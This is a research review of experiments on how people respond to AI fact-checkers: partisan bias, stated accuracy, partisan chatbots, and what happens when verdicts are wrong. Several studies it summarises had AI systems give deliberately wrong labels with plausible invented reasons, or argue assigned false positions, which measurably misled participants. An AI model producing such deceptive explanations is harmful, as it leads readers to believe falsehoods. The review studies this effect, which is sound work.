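A verdict on guns or immigration can be unwelcome as well as surprising, whereas few people hope for a particular answer to a question about the 2016 Olympics. Politics shapes both what people want to be true and what they expect. For example, someone who favours strict gun laws probably thinks they reduce crime, so they will welcome a claim that crime fell because fewer people owned guns and also find it likely. Most experiments on political claims record participants' politics but not how likely they thought each claim was, so it is hard to tell whether wishes or expectations explain their responses.

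### A false claim about guns

In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) built two experiments around one false claim. Participants read that gun ownership in Kentucky had fallen and that this had brought violent crime to its lowest level in 50 years. They then read an AI fact-checker's correction that gun ownership had not changed and so had nothing to do with the fall in crime. The researchers also told participants that a non-partisan group funded the checker. Participants then rated how much they believed the claim, from −3 to 3.

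The researchers combined participants' views on gun laws and their general political outlook into a "stance" score from 1 (very conservative and against gun control) to 7 (very liberal and in favour of it). The claim fit the views of people at the upper end, so the correction was unwelcome to them.

In the first experiment, 302 people estimated the checker's accuracy before they saw the correction. The average estimate was 70%, but estimates ranged from 0 to 100%, with a standard deviation of nearly 20 points. People who trusted AI in general gave higher estimates, and liberals did too, to a smaller extent. After the correction, people on average disbelieved the claim, with a mean belief of −0.78. Each extra point of stance was associated with 0.29 points more belief.

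In the second experiment, 1,072 people read the same correction and then learned that the checker was either 67% or 97% accurate. Each point of stance went with 0.43 points more belief in the 67% group and 0.28 in the 97% group. The published averages and slopes imply roughly these final beliefs at the two ends of the scale:

| | Told the checker is 67% accurate | Told it is 97% accurate |
|---|---|---|
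| Firmest opponents of gun control | −1.9 | −1.8 |
| Firmest supporters of gun control | +0.7 | −0.1 |

The stated accuracy made almost no difference to the opponents, who disbelieved the claim either way. It moved the supporters nearly a point, from slightly believing the claim to about neutral.

Amaddio and colleagues conclude that people use a checker's fallibility to dismiss corrections they dislike. The same pattern could appear without any dislike, since an accurate checker would also bring unbiased readers' beliefs closer together. The small effect of the 97% figure looks less like unbiased updating. A reader would have to have been 97% sure of a claim beforehand to be undecided after a checker that is right 97% of the time called it false. Perhaps participants did not believe the figure, since they rated the reliability of the "97% accurate" checker at 4.99 out of 7, against 4.53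 for the other one.

General trust in AI made a bigger difference than the stated accuracy. In the second experiment, each additional point of stance was associated with 0.42 points more belief among people with low trust, but only 0.13 among people with high trust. However, the researchers could not assign trust at random, and people who trust AI may differ from others in many other ways.

People also thought worse of the checker when its correction contradicted their side. Each point on the stance scale lowered the checker's reliability rating by 0.18 points in the 67% group and 0.08 in the 97% group. Amaddio and colleagues concede that this could be Bayesian updating. The smaller effect in the 97% group fits that explanation, since readers with firm information about a checker should change their view of it less after one surprising verdict. In the first experiment, however, participants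 had no information about the checker's accuracy, and stance had no significant effect on their ratings. Liberals initially expected more of the checker, which may have offset their disappointment.

Participants did not rate the claim before seeing the correction, so the experiments cannot show whether anyone's belief changed. The experiments also had no group that read the claim without a correction. Amaddio and colleagues partly fill this gap with earlier data from their laboratory, covering about 1,500 people who saw no correction. The correlation between gun-control attitudes and belief was 0.44 in those data, compared with 0.34 after a correction from the 67% checker and 0.23 after one from the 97% checker. If the samples are comparable, the corrections weakened the influence of politics on belief, and the influence that remained was already there before the correction.

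Using a single claim is just as serious a limitation. The claim favoured gun control, so the correction contradicted only liberals, and a matching false claim in favour of gun ownership might have produced a different result among conservatives. The difference between the two slopes is also statistically fragile. If stated accuracy had no influence on the slope, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. That figure is less convincing because the team pooled the main data with two pilot rounds whose results it had already looked at. Both experiments date from 2023, so people may now expect more than 70% accuracy.

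### ChatGPT labels on political headlines

Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, used a wider range of material. They showed 1,000 people 21 political headlines each and asked how accurate each one was and how likely they would be to share it, on scales from 0 to 10. They assigned participants at random to four groups:

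- no label
- labels from GroundNews, a service that classifies news by political leaning
- the same GroundNews labels reversed, so that they were wrong
- ChatGPT's assessment of the headline as accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or inaccurate

In the ChatGPT group, ratings followed the labels closely. The published test statistics imply that the label accounted for about a third of the variation in accuracy ratings, after setting aside the influence of politics. The label's effect varied only slightly with political alignment, and this interaction accounted for about 1% of the variation. Participants rated headlines from their own side higher when ChatGPT labeled them accurate and much lower when it labeled them inaccurate. If the labels caused this, people were accepting unfavorable verdicts on their own side's headlines, the reverse of what motivated reasoning predicts.

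It isn't clear that the labels caused the difference in ratings. Hoq and colleagues describe assigning people to groups at random, but not assigning labels to headlines at random, so each label seems to have been ChatGPT's actual verdict on that headline. ChatGPT would label a far-fetched headline "inaccurate", and people would rate it low even without the label. Comparing ratings of the same headline in the ChatGPT group and the group without labels would separate the effect of the label from that of the headline. Hoq and colleagues mention further models in which ratings rose after favourable labels and fell after unfavourable ones, but they give no figures for them.

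The comparison between whole groups is more reliable, because the researchers assigned participants to groups at random, and it does not support the title. GroundNews labels raised perceived accuracy the most, with ChatGPT's close behind. ChatGPT's labels had the largest effect only on willingness to share. Likes, comments and shares, which the researchers also varied at random, made no significant difference to either rating, so AI did outrank engagement. ChatGPT's labels also had a more even effect, raising ratings by similar amounts across the political spectrum. GroundNews labels worked well on headlines that matched a participant's politics but poorly on others, and they persuaded conservatives less than liberals and moderates.

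Hoq and colleagues classified the headlines by political leaning, not by truth, so their results cannot show whether any label improved discernment. All three kinds of label raised average ratings, apparently even the reversed ones, so part of the effect may come simply from having a label next to a headline.

The experiment also found less partisan bias than its summary suggests. Headlines that matched a participant's politics scored 2.13 points higher, but this figure applies to moderates, who preferred centrist headlines. The adjustments for liberals (−2.14) and conservatives (−2.03) almost exactly cancel that advantage. Both groups rated centrist headlines highest, ahead of those from their own side.

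### A probability score from Grok

Manghi, whose model of selective and non-selective mistrust appeared in the theory section, tested it on 76 people at the LUISS university laboratory in Rome. Participants first gave their positions on foreign policy, immigration, economic policy and LGBT rights. They then judged 30 short news items true or false, in three phases of ten, each with seven true items and three false ones. People wrote the false items in the first phase and ChatGPT wrote those in the other two, but participants were not told this. In the third phase, each item also came with a score from Grok, such as "true with a probability of 70 percent", presented only as an AI's assessment. Participants earned €5 for a correct answer on one randomly chosen item from each phase.

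Manghi then calculated an index of how strongly each participant's politics pushed them towards a mistake on each item. The index is 1 when someone with the most extreme view on an issue sees a false item that supports that view or a true item that undermines it. It is −1 when their politics push them equally hard towards the right answer, and 0 for someone in the middle.

| | Phase 1: no AI score | Phase 2: no AI score, false items by ChatGPT | Phase 3: AI score shown |
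|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 81.8% | 83.8% | 80.4% |
| False items accepted (share of all answers) | 8.6% | 7.9% | 7.5% |
| True items rejected (share of all answers) | 9.7% | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| Extra errors per point of the index | 6.3 points | 1.3 points | 15.2 points |

Over the whole experiment, each point of the index was associated with 7.8 percentage points more errors. Accuracy did not change significantly when the AI score appeared, but the link between politics and errors grew by 8.9 points compared with the first phase. Manghi suggests that the score made people warier of news in general and that they applied this wariness to news they disliked. The rise in rejected true items fits this idea, though it narrowly misses statistical significance.

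The new items in the third phase could also have strengthened the link between politics and errors, even if the AI had no effect. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, each phase had its own items, and nobody judged the third set without a score. LGBT rights, a subject on which many participants held strong views, made up 36% of the answers in the third phase, compared with 18% in the first and 7% in the second. Manghi's statistical controls barely change the result, but they allow only for some topics being harder than others, not for politics mattering more on some topics than on others.

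The experiment is also a limited test of how people used the score. Scores that favoured the correct answer more strongly did not significantly reduce errors. People made 26 points more errors when Grok's score was between 35% and 65%, or 16 points more after controls, whether or not the item suited their politics. Manghi interprets this as non-selective mistrust, in which people ignore any score near the middle. But Grok is most likely to be unsure about difficult items, and people would get more of those wrong anyway. As in the experiment on guns, nobody stated a belief before seeing the score. Participants were also right more than 80% of the time without help, so even a good score could not have improved their answers much.

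### Checkers with politics of their own

Some chatbots have a political reputation, and readers may discount a verdict because they think it comes from the other side. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested this with 705 Americans and, unlike the experiments above, recorded opinions before and after the verdict. The researchers built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One searched only left-leaning outlets such as the Guardian and MSNBC, and the other only right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart. The researchers also instructed each chatbot to express its side's principles. Participants saw examples of the outlets but were not told that the chatbots leaned left or right.

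Each participant rated their trust in eight headlines from 1 to 5, then questioned one of two chatbots about each headline and rated it again. Four headlines were true and four were false, and two of each four favoured each party. The 412 people in the first study used each chatbot for four headlines. The 293 people in the second study chose one chatbot and used it for all eight.

| Average change in trust after a correct verdict | First study | Second study |
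|---|---|---|
| True headlines | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headlines | −0.78 | −0.85 |

People moved towards correct verdicts even when the chatbot's politics opposed theirs. For false headlines, the political distance they perceived between themselves and the chatbot made no difference. It mattered only for true headlines that favoured the other party, and only in the first study. The published coefficients imply that when a headline was four points from a participant's own position on a seven-point scale, each additional point between the participant and the chatbot reduced the gain in trust by about 0.1. In these cases, a chatbot that participants placed at a moderate distance from themselves persuaded them most.

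*Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) describes a similar result for false news. Without a warning, participants rated its accuracy at 3.31 on average. A warning from a fact-checker on their own side lowered this to 2.34, and one from the other side to 2.31.

Politics had a stronger influence on which checker people chose. In He and colleagues' second study, 89% of liberals and 75% of moderates picked the left-leaning chatbot, while 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Taber and Lodge predicted this selection. It could matter more than resistance to individual verdicts if chatbots with different leanings reached different conclusions, but both chatbots in this study were right about most headlines.

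The second study is less clear about whether people keep more trust in false headlines that suit their politics. He and colleagues write that trust fell less for false headlines on a participant's own side. But the coefficient they give for political distance is positive (0.157), which by their definition of distance means trust fell less for headlines on the other side.

Someone who starts further from a verdict has more room to move towards it, so equal movement does not prove that people gave the verdict equal weight. He and colleagues also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from being asked again.

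### AI compared with human checkers

An AI might have an advantage on political claims if readers see it as neutral. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Chung, Moon and Jones-Jang, which the University of Florida's *Using Alternative Sources to Decrease Partisan Biases in the Fact-Checking Process* summarises. Democrats and Republicans read a made-up Facebook post with misinformation about one of the two parties, then a message saying the post was false. The researchers attributed the message to human experts, a crowd of users, an AI, or experts working with an AI. People rated the message as less credible when it cleared the opposing party. This difference was significantly smaller for the AI and the crowd than for the experts, although participants trusted the experts most overall.

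The gap between the two parties' ratings of a correction can shrink because the side it doesn't favor rates it higher or because the side it favors rates it lower, and only the first helps to correct false beliefs. Suppose a correction clears one party, and that party's supporters rate it 6 out of 7 when it comes from experts and 5 when it comes from an AI, while people on the other side rate it 4.5 in both cases. The gap shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5, but the AI has persuaded nobody who doubted the experts.

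Moon and Kahlor (2025), in *Fact-checking in the age of AI*, offer some evidence that AI corrections can reduce partisan bias. Their participants read false posts about climate change, nuclear energy or COVID-19 that attacked one party, then a correction from either human scientists or an AI. According to the University of Florida's *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online*, people were more likely to call the AI's correction objective and trustworthy, even when it cleared the other party. They also had less trust in stories that benefited their own side after an AI refuted those stories. Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang (2023), in *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, likewise report that AI labels reduced motivated reasoning. Won-Ki Moon worked on all three experiments, so the results are less independent than if separate teams had produced them.

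Other researchers find that the advantage of AI fact-checks over human ones depends on the reader's politics, but they disagree about which side it is greater for. Shan, Wattal and Thatcher tested 370 social media users in the United States and Britain with news from 2020 and 2022. CU Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) reports that AI checks lowered belief in false news more than human checks did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and paid more attention to the reputation of the news source.

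Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, showed invented posts to 1,450 Republicans and recorded whether they reacted, commented or reposted. The posts endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. AI labels reduced engagement with false posts more than labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no reliable effect. The effects were small, with labels of all kinds together lowering engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points from a baseline of 57.5%.

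These two results may both be right. Shan and colleagues asked about belief, whereas Hegemann counted reactions, and people can stop reposting something they still believe. Hegemann's experiment is also more recent, and many more people had used a chatbot by 2025. An AI can also do better than independent fact-checkers among Republicans just because Republicans distrust those fact-checkers.

A Penn State experiment suggests why comparisons of AI and human fact-checkers get different results. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* reports that Liao, Sundar and colleagues showed 291 Americans six headlines in simulated posts, some with labels from an AI and some with labels from people. Average trust in the two was about the same. Participants assumed that machines are objective and accurate, which raised their trust in the AI, but also that machines lack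 human judgment, which lowered it by a similar amount. They thought AI was better at spotting suspicious wording and people were better at combining evidence from several sources. If this explanation is right, readers should trust an AI most when they worry mainly about bias, as they may with party politics, and less when a claim seems to need interpretation. The experiment was not designed to test that prediction on partisans.

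In *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?*, Chua and Han (2026) told participants that an AI fact-checker came from either the United States or China. The country affected how credible participants found the news that the checker had flagged, partly by changing how credible they found the checker. This indirect effect depended on how much they cared about the issue, but not on how much they knew about AI. With only 139 responses, the experiment is too small to measure such differences precisely, but it shows that people can still have doubts about who is behind a fact-checker when they know it is an AI.

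People still react to a verdict along partisan lines when it comes from an AI. Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, showed 682 Americans partisan misinformation followed by AI verdicts that cited sources from their own side, the other side or a third party. Participants' opinions of the verdicts depended on whether the misinformation suited their politics. However, readers do not seem to judge a fact-check more harshly because it used AI. UCLA's *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (2024) reports that fact-checks improved discernment even among people who did not already view AI favourably. In some cases, Republicans saw less political bias in a fact-check when they knew that AI was involved.

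### Evidence without a verdict

Accepting a verdict means deferring to the checker, and some readers may resist for that reason alone. *Fake News and True News Assessment* (Baiyere, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of giving readers evidence without a verdict. The Smith School of Business at Queen's University in Canada describes this research in its article *Can This New Way to Fight Misinformation Work?* In three online experiments with more than 1,000 Americans, participants judged 22 true and false news claims. Some had no help, while others read either a summary of PolitiFact's evidence with its rating removed or the raw results of a web search for the claim.

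Good evidence improved accuracy by six to seven percentage points. According to a research brief from the Smith School of Business, people updated their judgments whether or not the claim matched their partisan leanings. This suggests that people do not simply reject unwelcome information, but it does not show that they gave welcome and unwelcome evidence equal weight.

In the third experiment, the researchers sorted individual pieces of evidence into helpful, related but unhelpful, and irrelevant. Weaker evidence tended to shift belief in true and false claims in the same direction, so people judged one kind better and the other worse. Irrelevant evidence, for example, could make people worse at recognising true claims. A chatbot that adds loosely related facts to its answer might therefore do harm even if every fact is correct.

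Search results became almost as useful as the PolitiFact summaries when participants had first unscrambled words about truth and lies, a task meant to put them in a critical frame of mind. The Queen's article says that neither good evidence nor this preparation was enough alone, but the paper's abstract contradicts this by reporting a general improvement from strong evidence.

None of these participants saw an AI verdict, so the experiments do not show that evidence works better than an AI's "false". The PolitiFact summaries may also have revealed whether the claim was true, even with the rating removed. These summaries most closely resemble the explanation in a chatbot's answer, and the results suggest that a relevant explanation can persuade readers on both political sides without relying on its author's authority.

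### Where the results agree and why they differ

Across these experiments, people on both political sides generally adjust their beliefs in response to verdicts and evidence, including unwelcome ones, but their politics still help to predict what they believe afterwards. These findings can seem contradictory because some researchers measured how much people's beliefs changed and others measured only their final beliefs.

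Much of the contrast between the two experiments probably arises because He and colleagues recorded trust ratings before and after the chatbot's verdict, while Amaddio and colleagues recorded only the final ratings. For example, a liberal might give a false headline that flatters the left 4 out of 5 for trust, and a conservative might give it 2.8. If a chatbot calls the headline false and each lowers their rating by 0.8, to 3.2 and 2, comparing the ratings before and after would show no effect of politics on the response. The final ratings alone would show that liberals still believed the headline more, but not that the 1.2-point gap existed before the chatbot answered. This difference in measurement does not explain why stated accuracy affected the result in Amaddio and colleagues' experiment.

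The results also depend on what participants rated. Politics often clearly influences opinions of the checker or its message, as in the Florida experiments and the study by Zhu and colleagues. But people can call a correction biased and still believe the claim a little less after reading it. A lower rating is also weak evidence of motivated reasoning, because readers have some reason to doubt a checker that contradicts them.

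The experiments differed just as much in what they showed participants. Amaddio and colleagues used a short correction from an unknown system, and Manghi used a bare number. The study by He and colleagues used a searchable chatbot that cited sources and took further questions. Readers can easily ignore a bare number they dislike, but to dismiss a sourced answer they have to find some fault with it. This might explain why the chatbots moved people on both sides while the scores in Rome had no clear benefit, but none of these experiments gave the same readers the same political claims in both forms.

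## Experiments in which the verdict is wrong

A verdict that cites sources is hard to dismiss, so it harms readers when it is wrong. Their own knowledge might protect them if it lets them recognise the errors. To test this, researchers show people both right and wrong verdicts and check whether they reject the wrong ones more often.

### What a wrong verdict does to belief

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 real political headlines to 2,159 people in the United States. Half the headlines were true, and half favoured each party. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. Within both sets, people saw one of four things:

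- no fact-check
- ChatGPT's check under every headline
- a button that revealed ChatGPT's check
- a check written by a person

The team first posted the work in 2023. Its ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and could not search the web, and PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* quotes DeVerna calling that version "now outdated". It caught most false headlines but rarely recognised a true one:

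| | ChatGPT: true | ChatGPT: unsure | ChatGPT: false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

People who saw ChatGPT's checks scored 4.5 percentage points lower on discernment than people who saw none, though the difference could be due to chance (95% interval −10.0 to +0.9). The effect size d, which is the difference divided by the spread of individual scores, was −0.15. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

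The average hides two harmful effects. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT labelled false fell by 12.8 points (d = −0.38, interval −18.7 to −6.9). Belief in the two false headlines for which ChatGPT gave an unsure verdict rose by 9.1 points (d = 0.22, interval 1.7 to 16.4). The 18 correct "false" verdicts produced no significant fall in belief, perhaps because most participants already doubted those headlines. The harmful effects were measured on only four and two headlines, so some of their size may be due to those particular stories.

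The rise after "unsure" suited this set of headlines, even though it looks like a mistake. Of the 15 headlines that got that answer, 13 were true. Participants had no way to learn this, since nobody told them which headlines were true. ChatGPT called 22 of the 40 headlines false, so participants may have taken "unsure" as a mild endorsement by comparison.

The checks written by a person raised discernment by 18.1 points (d = 0.50, interval 12.0 to 24.0), mostly by raising belief in true headlines. The comparison was uneven, because those checks were always right, opened by stating plainly whether the claim was true or false, and commented on whether the publisher was trustworthy. Participants did not know that a person had written them. The researchers also added this group a year later, at reviewers' request. The result is good evidence that correct, definite verdicts improve discernment,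 but weak evidence that human authorship does.

People who had the button opened about 22 of the 40 checks on average, but most opened either nearly all of them or very few. For false headlines that ChatGPT correctly labelled false, belief was 29 points higher when people had opened the check than when they had not (d = 0.63). Belief was also 28 points higher for false headlines it was unsure about (d = 0.64), but 17 points lower for true headlines it mislabelled (d = −0.35). Because participants chose which checks to open, these differences don't show that correct checks increased belief in false headlines. People inclined to believe headlines may also be more inclined to open checks. The researchers assigned the button itself at random, and discernment in the group that had it was within 0.3 points of discernment in the group with no checks.

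The closest follow-up with a newer model, though not an exact repeat, is the pair of experiments by He and colleagues with partisan chatbots built on GPT-5.1. These chatbots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot and the kind of headline, and on average they helped. Their mistakes also moved people:

| Average change in trust (scale of 1 to 5) | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
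|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answered "true" | +0.93 and +1.09 | +0.45 and +0.27 |
| Chatbot answered "false" | −0.78 and −0.85 | −0.96 and −1.02 |

A "false" verdict lowered trust in true headlines at least as much as in false ones. By Cliff's delta, a measure of how far two sets of ratings separate, the effects were practically identical, at 0.37 in the first study and 0.42 in the second when the verdict was wrong, and 0.37 and 0.41 when it was right. The slightly larger falls for true headlines may be because readers trusted them more to begin with.

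When the chatbot wrongly called a false headline true, it raised belief much less than when it correctly called a true headline true, even though belief in false headlines had more room to rise. People may have recognised something wrong with the false headlines, or the chatbot may have argued less convincingly when it had no good evidence to cite. People showed no comparable resistance when the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false.

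The finding about uncertainty did not hold for the GPT-5.1 chatbots. When they answered "unverifiable", trust in false headlines fell by 0.49 and 0.66 points in the two studies. Trust in true headlines fell by 0.63 points in one study and rose by 0.19 in the other. These results need not conflict with the earlier finding, because an explicit label differs from GPT-3.5's hedging paragraphs.

Average results were better with the newer model, apparently because it was right more often, not because people had learned to spot its errors. AI labels may also influence people more than labels from other sources. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) compared warnings attributed to different sources and found those attributed to AI slightly more effective overall.

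### Why a reason makes an error worse

In the experiment on health statements described earlier, most participants still judged correctly after seeing a wrong verdict alone, but not when the wrong verdict came with a plausible explanation. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured the same difference for news.

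The 589 participants rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI label for each, and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only the label, and others also saw a reason. GPT-3 wrote the reasons for both right and wrong labels by completing sentences such as "This is FALSE because". The team generated several reasons for each headline, used software to pick those closest to the headline's subject, and kept 28 headlines, so participants saw GPT-3's best reasons. The main results come from 11,780 ratings of news headlines. Other participants rated trivia, and the counts suggest that only about half the sample judged news, rating each headline twice.

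A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason increased both effects by a little under half, or a further 0.32 and 0.72 points. According to the paper, its statistical model compares wrong labels with right ones, so these figures probably show the difference between people who got wrong information and people who got right information, not how far anyone moved from their first rating.

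Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. Some difference is to be expected, because people with any ability to tell true from false will disagree with wrong verdicts more often than with right ones. If someone rates a true headline 4, an honest explanation can raise that rating by 1 point at most, while a deceptive one can lower it by 3.

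Some of the reasons would not have supported their labels even if they were true. One of the paper's examples is the false headline that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. The invented reason "Because vaccine factories emit more greenhouse gas than any other industry" would prove the headline if it were true, but "Because vaccine factories emit greenhouse gas" would not. On false headlines, logically invalid reasons like the second left belief 0.35 points lower than valid ones did.

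Danry and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed the missing logical link. They may have, but invalid reasons also tend to assert less, which alone may make them less persuasive. When the AI called true headlines false, the validity of its reasons made no significant difference. The estimate (−0.31) points towards invalid reasons lowering belief more than valid ones, which is not what one would expect if readers were noticing bad logic.

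*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared giving people explanations with letting them read the evidence. The 80 participants, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims that other people had written from Wikipedia pages to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. Another also got the ten most relevant Wikipedia passages. A third got a short explanation, including a verdict, that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages.

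People got 59% of claims right without help, 73% with passages and 74% with GPT-3.5's explanation. They took about 1 minute a claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the passages. But GPT-3.5 was right on only 78% of the claims. On the claims it got right, people who read its explanation scored 87%, compared with 61% for people without help. On the claims it got wrong, people who read its explanation scored 35%, compared with 49% for people without help.

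The drop from 49% to 35% is less certain than the paper's title implies. With 16 people in each group and large differences between individuals, a drop that large would arise by chance nearly one time in ten. The difference between the explanation (35%) and the passages (54%) on the claims the AI got wrong is more certain.

### How far knowledge protects

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recorded what people thought before they heard from the AI, which neither Si and colleagues nor DeVerna and colleagues did. They had 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judge claims about the disease before and after three rounds of discussion with a GPT-4o adviser. The researchers assigned the adviser to argue "true" or "false" regardless of the facts, so it was wrong about half the time.

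In 140 sessions, the participant began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Only 49.3% still had the right answer afterwards. In 83 sessions, the participant began with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, and 74.7% switched to it. Participants kept their answer about half the time when they were right and about a quarter of the time when they were wrong, so being right gave them only a little protection against an adviser who disagreed.

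Many of those right answers may have been guesses. People in these sessions were right 61% of the time at first. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it for only 23% of claims, and nearly two-thirds of their right answers were lucky guesses. Giving up a lucky guess doesn't mean ignoring one's own knowledge. Across all sessions with a single adviser, whether the adviser was right or wrong, people abandoned 27% of the right answers they had held with high confidence, compared with 41% of those they had held with low confidence.

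Mainstream participants were easier to mislead than sceptics. When the adviser was wrong, 39.5% of them kept their right answers, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. A correct adviser persuaded sceptics almost as often as it persuaded mainstream participants (72.1% against 77.5%), so general wariness of AI does not easily explain the difference. Sound general views about the pandemic evidently did not help people much with specific claims about it.

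*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found far more resistance to wrong advice. It reanalysed ten data sets with over 41,000 human decisions, including judgments of news headlines, faked videos and skin lesions. People kept their right answer 80% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted them, but they also kept their wrong answer 66% of the time when it rightly contradicted them. Most of the protection came from a general reluctance to change answers, which also led people to reject correct advice. The advice in these data sets was usually a bare recommendation or a probability, which is easier to ignore than a chatbot that argues for three rounds.

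Thinking they know a topic well doesn't protect people from wrong verdicts either. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, participants who called themselves knowledgeable about a topic made better use of correct labels but were no more resistant to wrong ones. When a wrong label came with a reason, they believed false headlines slightly more than other participants did. Danry and colleagues suggest that they were overconfident, but the experiment didn't test their actual knowledge. Another possible explanation is that the AI's reason made them feel well informed, since they appear to have rated their knowledge after reading it.

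Reasoning ability made no significant difference, but Danry and colleagues measured it with only three questions from a cognitive reflection test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. With so few questions, the study could have missed a modest benefit. People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by wrong labels, though adding reasons to the labels did not increase their disadvantage.

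The comments that Si and colleagues collected show that people's own knowledge both helped and misled them. When people judged a claim correctly despite a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labelled as false a claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in the Bronx, a contradiction that readers could catch without knowing anything about Hughes. When people judged a claim incorrectly despite a correct explanation, the most common reason (46%) was personal knowledge or a guess. One participant accepted a false claim about a music room for prisoners at Alcatraz because of a memory from a tour.

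*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for a later model, GPT-4o. In its think-aloud study, 16 people used the model to answer factual questions. They agreed with 33 of its 34 right answers and 9 of its 13 wrong ones. Across the whole study, people reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. Others asked ChatGPT again when its answers conflicted. One noticed that it had given two different years for the debut of Tesla's first car, and worked out the answer over three more rounds of questions.

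All this evidence comes from questions on which people's own knowledge was unlikely to help. Si and colleagues used claims designed to fool people, and the main experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* used only questions that fewer than half of a trial group could answer. A nurse who reads a wrong verdict about wound care may do much better than these participants. The results apply more directly to the usual case, in which people ask because they don't know the answer.

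### How a higher average can hide the harm

Si and colleagues' figures show how a tool can raise average accuracy while making people worse at judging the claims it gets wrong. The last column of the table shows how many of 100 claims each group would judge correctly if the AI were right about 78 and wrong about 22, as GPT-3.5 was. Each total is the group's accuracy on the claims the AI got right multiplied by 78, plus its accuracy on the others multiplied by 22. These illustrative totals differ slightly from the published averages because of rounding and because participants saw different claims. The table also includes a group that read AI explanations for both sides and a group that read the passages together with the ordinary explanation.

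| | Accuracy when the AI is right | Accuracy when the AI is wrong | Correct out of 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% | 58.4 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 73.5 |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% | 75.6 |
| AI explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | 69.3 |
| Passages and AI explanation | 87% | 43% | 77.3 |

With the explanation, people correctly judge about 20 more of the 78 claims the AI gets right than they do with no help, and about 3 fewer of the 22 it gets wrong, so the average rises by 17. If these rates of belief stayed the same, the explanation would raise the average even with an AI that was right only 35% of the time, because unaided people were close to guessing.

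The average counts every judgment equally, but the drop in accuracy is concentrated on particular claims. If 10,000 people read a claim that the AI gets wrong, the number who judge it correctly falls from 4,900 to 3,500, and most readers believe the wrong thing about the same story. The harm is worse when the AI's errors cluster on one subject. DeVerna and colleagues found that ChatGPT seldom recognised true news, which they attribute partly to its lack of information about recent events.

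A more accurate AI gives fewer wrong verdicts, but it doesn't help readers judge the claims it still gets wrong. If an AI were right 95% of the time and people believed it at the same rates, they would judge about 84 of 100 claims correctly with its explanation and 60 without it. On the five claims the AI got wrong, they would still be correct only 35% of the time, and might well do worse, since people have better reason to trust an AI that is nearly always right.

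### What the remedies cost

The remedy that Si and colleagues tested most directly was to show participants two GPT-3.5 explanations side by side, one of why a claim was true and one of why it was false. On claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, accuracy rose from 35% to 56%. On claims where it was right, accuracy fell from 87% to 73%, because people now had to choose between two arguments and the model could argue well for a falsehood. For example, it supported a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre by listing him as third in all-time wins instead of fifth.

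In the example of 100 claims, showing both sides corrects about 5 judgments that would have been wrong but makes about 11 wrong that would have been right. It would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than 60% of the time. People shown the Wikipedia passages instead did slightly better on claims the AI got right and about as well on claims it got wrong.

Rahman and colleagues tested a more interactive version, in which two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds and the participant could question both. Final accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 60.0% after discussion with a single adviser. But the single adviser was right only half the time, which makes debate look better by comparison. The published figures imply that people corrected about 45% of their wrong first answers after a debate, compared with 75% when a single adviser correctly disagreed with them.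 They abandoned only about 15% of their right answers after a debate, compared with 51% when a single adviser wrongly disagreed. If people responded in the same way to a more reliable adviser, their final accuracy would be higher with a single adviser than with debate once the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. Current chatbots with web search exceed that accuracy on many written claims.

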